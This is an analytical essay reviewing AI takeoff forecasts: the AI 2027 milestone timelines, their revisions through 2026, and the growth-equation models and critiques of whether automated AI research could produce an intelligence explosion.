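In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) defined the stages by comparison with the staff of a leading AI company:

- A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer and 30 times faster. It is also cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human researcher on 5% of its computing budget.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole of AI research, including deciding which experiments to run.
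- A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, measured in ratios. If the best researcher is worth five median ones, this AI is worth 25 of the best.
- Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professional in every cognitive task.

The dates below assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the company does not increase the computing power it uses to train its models after that. The last column shows how much AI speeds up progress in software, meaning the algorithms and data behind the models.

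| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Date in the story | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | – | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 | 2,000 |

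### Dating the superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two models to estimate when the first milestone, a superhuman coder, would arrive. One extends the time-horizon trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. It assumes the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. The horizon a superhuman coder would need was much less certain. Nikola Jurkovic estimated about 1.5 months, while Eli Lifland estimated ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

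Ten working years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or a little over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, those take 73 months and end in April 2031. But Lifland gave a 45% chance to this steady trend and an equal chance to a faster one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, the same doublings take 37 months and end in April 2028. Infinitely many doublings would take 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. This is singular growth, like von Foerster's, and the choice of target hardly changes the forecast, since the curve reaches every horizon from ten years upward between April and December 2028.

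The model also included AI speeding up research along the way. With this and some smaller adjustments, Lifland's median settings gave September 2028 for the steady trend and January 2027 for the faster one.

The second model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR designed. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would reach about the level of the best humans on it, then added time for each remaining difference between the test and real work. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch filled in the same model. Their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were as follows:

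| Gap between the test and the job | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests or clear instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 74.6 |

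Lifland got a median of 2028 from this model, and FutureSearch got 2032. All the forecasters then adjusted for things outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Their final medians for the superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

### Turning research years into months

For each later gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help and without more computers. They then divided by the speed-up from AI. Here is the calculation for the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher:

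1. Reaching an AI as good as the company's median researcher takes about 10 years' worth of human research in total, and matching the best researcher takes another 5. The total therefore grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15.
2. The next gap is twice as large in ratio terms, so the total must grow by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, from 15 years to almost 34. That is about 19 more years of human research.
3. AI does this research 25 times as fast as people at the start of the gap and 250 times as fast at the end. At a constant 25 the gap would take nine months, and at a constant 250 it would take four weeks.
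4. If the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each year's worth of research, the time is

(19 / 25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 = 0.30 years

This agrees with the published simulation's median of 0.3 years. The same calculation for the last gap, with 95 years of human research and a speed-up rising from 250 to 2,000 times, gives about two months.

The three gaps add up to roughly 118 years of human research, which the forecast fits into about one year. If the speed-up stayed at 5, closing them would take 24 years. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the speed-ups, for which there was little evidence. To get a speed-up of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland first supposed that every researcher worked 30 times faster. They estimated from informal polls that progress would be only 7 times faster, because the computers would be no faster. They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many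 researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one, then cut the result by about half because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The 2.5 came partly from eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A second method, using an existing survey of five researchers, gave 24. A third multiplied a list of separate improvements and gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside mainly because it felt too high. They said they relied on intuition because there was not enough evidence to do otherwise.

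### How the uncertainty grows

Step 1 of the calculation uses 5 years for the move from a median to a top researcher, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range was 1 to 25 years. At 1 year, crossing the next gap takes 11 × 1.1² − 11, or 2.3 years of human research. At 25 years, it takes 35 × 3.5² − 35, or nearly 400 years. A 25-fold range for one gap therefore produces a 170-fold range for the next. For the final gap, the published range is 2.4 years to a million years.

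The range of calendar dates widens in the same way. The 80% interval is a year wide for the superhuman AI researcher, about seven years for the superintelligent one, and more than seventy for superintelligence. Almost all of the widening is at the late end, since the early ends of the three intervals are only three months apart. The forecast is therefore more informative about how soon superintelligence could arrive than about how long it might take.

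All these intervals also start from a fixed date for the superhuman coder. Lifland's 80% range for that date ran from 2026 to after 2050.

### Critics and replies

The FutureSearch forecasters were the first to dissent, publishing later dates alongside Lifland's. Their *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* also argues that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. *Comments on AI 2027* raises a related objection to the list of gaps, that people are bad at guessing what a job requires and so find new gaps after closing the old ones. The reply there concedes that people once wrongly thought winning at chess would require general intelligence, but argues that earlier tests were more obviously far from the real work. I think the objection correctly suggests that the forecast is too early, since Lifland's 5.5 months for anything overlooked looks small beside the 37 months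 he gave to the gaps he could name.

Other critics disputed the speed-ups. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that cannot go faster limits the speed of the whole. For research to go 25 times faster, at most 4% of the work can stay at its old speed. The limit is 0.4% for a 250-fold speed-up and 0.05% for a 2,000-fold one. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that such bottlenecks could hold back the later stages.

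*Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* replies that the milestones already cover the weakest skill, since an AI that is slow at one essential part of research is not yet a superhuman researcher. On this view, the disagreement is about how many years of human research each gap needs. The reply addresses missing skills but not the wait for experiments, which can't finish faster than the chips can run them. Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for this wait in their sevenfold figure. For figures above 25-fold, they relied on AI choosing much better experiments. They thought that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least a thousand times better at this than the best people, though no evidence yet comes close to testing that estimate.

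Some criticisms led to corrections. In May 2025 Lifland changed the models, and his median for the superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 in the time-horizon model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. The project also admitted that a graph it had shared contained an error and showed faster progress than a typical run of the model.

In December 2025, another mistake came to light in how the code calculated AI's speed-up of research. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway to that point, the model should have used a speed-up of 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The mistake moved the median date by about nine months.

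### Longer forecasts, then shorter ones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 31, 2025) replaced both earlier models. It follows AI as it automates coding, then research taste (judgment about which experiments to run), and then improves itself without people. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human coding staff. This standard is easier to meet than the one for the superhuman coder because it doesn't require a thirtyfold gain in speed.

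With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old time-horizon model did with its faster curve. About two of those years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had assumed that software would never become harder to improve. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and updated settings each added about a year. The project said that improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

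The expected takeoff slowed too. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before, which produces an explosion. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving, though doublings still got faster in 38% of simulations. Some runs reached superintelligence within months. In others, the explosion stalled until the company bought more computers, which would look more like a pseudo-singularity.

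The model's forecast differed from Kokotajlo's sense that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. He also suspected that a temporary surge in reinforcement learning had caused the recent speed-up in time horizons. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but it hasn't come yet.

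*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the original scenario, published in April 2025, takeoff runs from January to December 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from 32 to 49 months after publication, or December 2027 to May 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power, the project moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

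The 65% figure averages very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the faulty graph. Averaging the 15 predictions directly, instead of by category, gives 75%, because it puts more weight on computing power, the subject of seven predictions. The project later raised its overall figure to about 75%.

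By then the forecast timelines were getting shorter again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both main forecasters' dates for an automated coder more than a year earlier. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly and conceded that nobody knew what time horizon, if any, an automated coder needs. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

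| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
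| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All six authors of the Q3.5 update | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The rows use different milestones, so they are not directly comparable, but the last change is larger than the difference in dates because a superhuman AI researcher can also do the coding. In eleven months, Lifland went from expecting automated coding in mid-2032 to expecting automation of the whole research process in 2027.

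### The update of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the last change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. They now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development.

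They reached the new dates in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of recent improvement in research taste gave a superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. They also selected only the AI Futures Model simulations that had produced a speed-up of 1.7, and the median date in those was February 2027.

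Most of these methods extrapolate from the same burst of progress, much of it at one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Filtering the simulations has a further problem, because a result that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that in that case a speed-up of 1.7 had a 50% probability. The model gave that result a 4% probability, so after seeing it, that person should raise the 10% to 58%. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations of the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

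Time horizons put AI well behind the scenario, although the speed-up puts it ahead. In a typical run of the original model that kept pace with *AI 2027*, the 80% horizon would be about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November results imply about 7 hours, which is four doublings short. Part of the shortfall comes from METR's harder tasks, and the companies also have stronger models that they haven't released.

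Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the next step, from research ability to general ability. METR's evidence is about automating AI research. People who expect general AI much later usually think the difficulty lies elsewhere, for instance in collecting data from other fields, and faster research at Anthropic doesn't address that difficulty. The objection seems right, and the project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

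### What the scenario got right and what nobody can test yet

*AI 2027* was right about the direction of events and, so far, about their order. It predicted that coding agents would improve before AI researchers did, because a computer can check code more easily than anyone can judge a research idea. It also predicted that companies would concentrate on AI that helps build AI. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project found that AI was helping a good deal with coding and much less with the rest of research. Some of the scenario's other correct predictions were easy, such as that companies would train models to follow a written specification, which they already did in April 2025. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project estimated that the real lead was two months at most.

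The dates have been much less reliable. The authors lengthened their forecasts during 2025 and shortened them during 2026. If the latest forecasts are right, the careful revision of December 2025 moved the dates in the wrong direction, and the original most likely year would be more accurate than the medians the authors trusted more. One correct year would still be weak evidence for the method, because the model behind it contained a bug and left out diminishing returns.

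The scenario's first deadline, March 2027, is three months away, and the November forecast comes due at the end of that year. Outsiders may have trouble judging whether either is met. Lifland and colleagues roughly define a superhuman AI researcher as one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company is unlikely to face that choice openly, and its decision would depend on internal models that the public cannot examine.

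The stages after that have no track record. Nobody has observed a 25-fold research speed-up, let alone a 250-fold or 2,000-fold one. If the later milestones arrive, their dates will show whether the gaps between them lasted months or decades. They won't show whether 19 and 95 years were good estimates of the time humans would need to do the research without AI, because no company will do it that way to find out. Errors in the estimates of human research time and speed-up could also cancel out and produce a correct date.

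## Equations for AI that improves AI

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated each gap between milestones separately. Other researchers use a single equation to describe the whole feedback loop and forecast whether progress would speed up or die out once AI did the research. These equations don't predict when AI would start doing the research.

### The growth equation

Many models of AI improving AI reduce to one formula, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

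dA/dt = k·A^r

A is a measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is the amount by which it grows per year. The constant k sets the pace (Moravec's 2003 equation was the case where k is 1), and the exponent r determines how strongly growth depends on the capability AI already has. There are three regimes:

- If r is less than 1, capability keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls.
- If r is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate.
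- If r is greater than 1, the percentage rate keeps rising and capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this singular growth.

In the third regime, if A starts at 1, the wait is 1 / (k(r − 1)) years. With k at 1 per year, the equation gives these levels of capability:

| r | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 36 | Never |
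| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 | Never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 | Never |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 169 | 37,650 | After 100 years |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | Infinite | After 10 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | Infinite | Infinite | After 2 years |

A forecaster who measured capability after one year with a 10% error could not reliably tell the four middle rows apart. Yet capability reaches infinity nine years later in one of them, 99 years later in another, and never in the other two. Doubling k would halve all the waiting times but would not change which rows reach infinity.

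Most singular growth happens just before the end. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite about three days later, at 18 months.

The exponent usually comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. It has the same form as the one MacAskill and Moorhouse used:

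dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ (at most 1) accounts for duplicated work, and β (greater than 0) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances.

The outcome can change if A is the efficiency of AI researchers, because a fixed stock of chips can run more of them as A rises. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so L is proportional to A and the exponent becomes

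r = 1 + λ − β

Singular growth therefore requires λ to exceed β, so that the extra research outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Ord points out that this is an explosion in the amount of AI labor, since the model holds each AI researcher's intelligence constant. AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### Returns to software research

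In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) applied this reasoning to AI that can do every task in AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed, so that progress would have to come from software alone. They call runaway progress of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

Their toy example begins with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the second doubling requires 6 papers and the third requires 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

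Now suppose the second doubling takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings speed up only if the number of papers needed for each one grows by less than a factor of two.

Eth and Davidson summarize this in one number, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. If the first doubling takes a month and researchers don't duplicate one another's work, the returns have these effects:

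| Returns | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Never completed |
| 1 | The same | Never completed |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 23 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 9 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 3.6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months |

Even a fizzle could be fast for a while. With returns of 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

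Eth and Davidson also call their number r, and it also has a threshold of 1, but it differs from the exponent in the growth equation. In Jones's terms, their r is the returns, λ/β, while the exponent is 1 + λ − β. Both are greater than 1 whenever λ is larger than β, but the same returns can go with different exponents. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns are 2 and the exponent is 1.5. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the returns are still 2 but the exponent is 1.1. With k at 1, the equation reaches infinity after 2 years in the first case and 10 in the second, so the returns alone don't determine how long an explosion would take.

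### Estimating the returns

A rough estimate of the returns is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson found that efficiency on large problems had improved by 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year. Dividing one by the other gives 4. For several other fields they used estimates from the research group Epoch AI:

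| Field | Central estimate of returns |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of these fields, but its 90% range ran from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimate also reflects how much compute a developer needs to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute a developer needs to run one. They raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4, mainly because such figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the hardware would be fixed. Both adjustments rest on judgment and are as large as the differences between most of the fields.

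Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, argue that researchers disagree because all this work has used flawed data and models. One problem is that computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers. If half of past software progress came from having more computing power for experiments, crediting all of the progress to researchers would make the returns look twice as high as they are.

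The estimates have not become much more certain since. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, reviewed the evidence. They cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI. If returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held research back, they calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

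### When AI can do only some of the research

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

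Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, progress is soon limited by how fast people finish the tasks that AI can't do. Improving only capability spreads a fixed supply of computing over more and more tasks. In this model, an explosion doesn't require AI to ever automate every task, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

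The efficiency figure compares two growth rates. Each year, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient in the computing it needs to reach a given level of performance. The staff of leading AI companies, used as a measure of research effort, has grown by a factor of about 2.4 per year. Efficiency has doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate capability. If the lengths of AI research tasks are distributed like those in METR's test, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After subtracting the progress that came from more computing, Tadepalli estimated a return on capability of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

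Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw from ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. The simulations also leave out researchers' need for computing to run experiments and training, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the return on capability to about 4.1, but would hardly change the chance of an explosion. Forecasters who track only time horizons therefore miss efficiency, the condition that is more likely to fail.

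### The evidence on computing power

A larger AI workforce would still have to share a fixed number of chips for its experiments. Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress, however much there is of the other.

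*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices. It used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so if companies can easily replace labor with computing, they should have bought far more computing per employee.

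Whitfill and Wu tried two models and got opposite answers. When they counted total computing, the elasticity was 2.58, so an explosion was possible. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest AI models, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The largest AI models had grown so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages.

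Whitfill and Wu show that, in that case, an explosion could happen only if further improvements became easier to find as software got better. A fixed staff of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training. That ratio comes from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, keeping the ratio constant implies that the number of large experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

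Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of computing power. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before running them, and stop them once the result is clear. Some improvements, such as better tools around a finished model, need little computing power.

Reducing the compute each experiment needs helps much less if every experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model. More efficient algorithms let a company run larger experiments but also let it train larger models, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what works at a large scale. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss from much smaller models suggests that they sometimes can. But Chan and colleagues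 note that small experiments may reveal little about which methods work at the largest scales, and they call the evidence mixed.

Eth and Davidson raise another possibility that would make an explosion less likely. As computing power grew, researchers could look for methods that only worked at the new scale, and each time they may have found the easy ones first. If hardware were fixed, they would have no new scales to explore, so returns to research could fall faster than we would predict from the historical record.

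In reality, companies would keep buying chips. Revenue from AI pays for more chips, which run more and better AI, which brings in more revenue. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year, and says the evidence is stronger for this feedback loop than for one driven by software improvements. People who think the chip loop matters most generally expect an intelligence explosion spread over 5 to 20 years, while those who stress software expect one lasting 3 to 12 months.

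### Training time

Each new generation of AI also has to be trained, and Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If training kept taking that long, a company could complete only about four generations a year, however many AI researchers it had.

Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make the next run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, an infinite series of runs would take 20 months in total. If each takes 75% as long, the total is 8 months.

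On this view, training time delays an explosion without preventing it. But the calculation works only if runs can keep getting shorter without limit. In the 90% case, the fiftieth run would already have to finish in about eight hours.

### Super-exponential growth without infinity

Ord shows that the growth equation makes infinity look easier to reach than it is. In that equation, any growth faster than exponential is singular, but this follows from the assumption that growth depends on A raised to a fixed power. Suppose instead that

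dA/dt = A·ln(A)

The percentage growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. If A starts at 2.7, it reaches 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. But A remains finite at every future date.

A forecaster can test whether another equation gives singular growth by adding up the time each small increase in A takes. Growth is singular if the total time from the starting level to infinity is finite. The total is infinite if A grows at a rate of A·ln(A), but finite if it grows at a rate of A raised to the power 1.01. Few formulas fall between exponential and singular growth, and Ord would regard them as little more than a curiosity if improvement were perfectly continuous.

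AI that improves AI advances in steps, because each round of improvement takes time. Ord compares this to the howl a microphone makes when it picks up its own loudspeaker. If the speaker is 30 meters away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. In AI development, each step may last months.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and each six-month round adds the square of the current level of capability. Capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two and a half years. If growth follows the same rule continuously, capability reaches infinity after six months. With rounds of a fixed length, it never does, because only a finite number of rounds can happen by any date and each adds a finite amount.

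Singular growth is possible in separate rounds only if the rounds get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from those rounds add up to an infinite total.

Suppose the rounds take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on, with the nth round taking 6/n months. A hundred rounds take 2.6 years and a million take 7.2 years, but the total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so growth is not singular, however large the gain from each round. If the first round still takes 6 months but each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many rounds take five years in total. Growth is then singular even if each round adds the same small amount.

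Falling doubling times aren't enough to determine which case applies, because they also occur whenever each round brings a larger percentage gain. Ord describes an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. In many economic models, this pattern would be a sign of growth toward infinity. But if the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would never become infinite, though it would grow about 310-fold in a year and 81-million-fold in two.

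Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools around itself, but they would probably run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Other loops involve training a model or designing a new way to make chips, which can take months or decades. He therefore considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have four phases:

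1. AI capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially again, at a much faster rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The equations for singular growth might describe the second phase well and then fail. On this path, a forecaster would most want to know how short the rounds can get and how high the ceiling is, but can't learn either from first-phase data.

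Progress could also be very fast without any change in the shape of the curve. If AI simply made human-style research ten times faster, it would produce ten years of progress every year.

### What measurements can show

Ord's two conditions concern the whole future of the process, so data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about what comes later. Rounds of improvement that have each been 10% shorter than the last may stop getting shorter once they take a month. A feedback loop that looks weak today may become much stronger after a new discovery.

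Ord still considers measurements useful. If doubling capability more than doubles progress per year, that is some evidence for an explosion, and the opposite result is some evidence against one. But the evidence is limited, especially near the threshold. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, 1.07, is very close to the threshold, as is much of Eth and Davidson's range.

The choice of measure also affects the result. If a chess program's rating rises linearly, by the same number of points every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

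Ord finds that this particular problem matters less for singular growth. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does so on the same date, so switching between the two scales cannot create or remove the singularity.

Some changes of measure remove an infinity. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable, the time between its failures goes to infinity, while its success rate only rises to 100%. METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures, and Ord points out that an AI with an infinite time horizon might still be less intelligent than a person. It could lack creativity, or the ability to learn from a few examples and keep learning on the job.

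For the same reason, a time horizon rising toward infinity would be poor evidence of an intelligence explosion. The time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can handle, and an AI that handles longer tasks does not necessarily complete each round of AI research faster.

### Harder ideas and hard limits

Thorstad argues that claims of sustained explosive growth are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence, particularly because good ideas usually get harder to find. Drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and people into the research.

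The chip example also shows why declining productivity does not rule out an explosion. An eighteenfold increase in research is a little over four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the same period. Each doubling of research then produced about five doublings in the number of transistors, so the returns were about 5, far above the threshold, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Eth and Davidson estimate similar returns of about 5 for graphics chips and 7 for computing hardware in general, but warn that these figures may be too high.

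Thorstad's argument about how long high returns would last is stronger. An intelligence explosion requires fast growth to continue while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude, and we can't infer from past growth that it will. Thorstad cites von Foerster's population curve as an example of wrongly assuming that past growth will continue. Eth and Davidson agree that returns must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do. They argue that this limit is probably far above the human level, since people differ widely in ability and there is no reason to expect evolution to have produced the most intelligent mind possible. Their argument makes room for a large increase plausible, but it doesn't show how returns would change along the way.

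In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh accepts that superhuman AI is likely and disputes only that runaway growth in its intelligence would follow. One of his best arguments, in his view, is that doing a task well is different from improving the ability to do it. Better speech recognition, for example, had not led to better methods of machine learning. That was fair in 2016, but AI has since made some improvements of this kind. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found a way to cut the training time of language models by 1%. This proves that AI can help improve AI, although a 1% gain is far too small to show that the process could sustain itself.

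Walsh also argues that problems may get harder faster than AI gets better. For some problems, each additional element doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements. Other problems are undecidable, so no computer can solve them. An AI could run into these limits and still be far better than people, who face them too. The limits would prevent an intelligence explosion only if AI research itself became that kind of problem, and there is no good evidence on whether it will.

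Walsh and Thorstad question what it would mean for intelligence to grow explosively. Walsh notes that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad considers the claim that AI became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years (the result of 25 doublings) and asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for this to be true.

Ord's result about logarithms answers part of this objection, because some conclusions hold on either scale. The economic models avoid the rest by measuring how much research AI can do. But their conclusions are about research output, so a forecast of superintelligence needs a further argument that more research output would produce it.

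### What a forecaster would need to know

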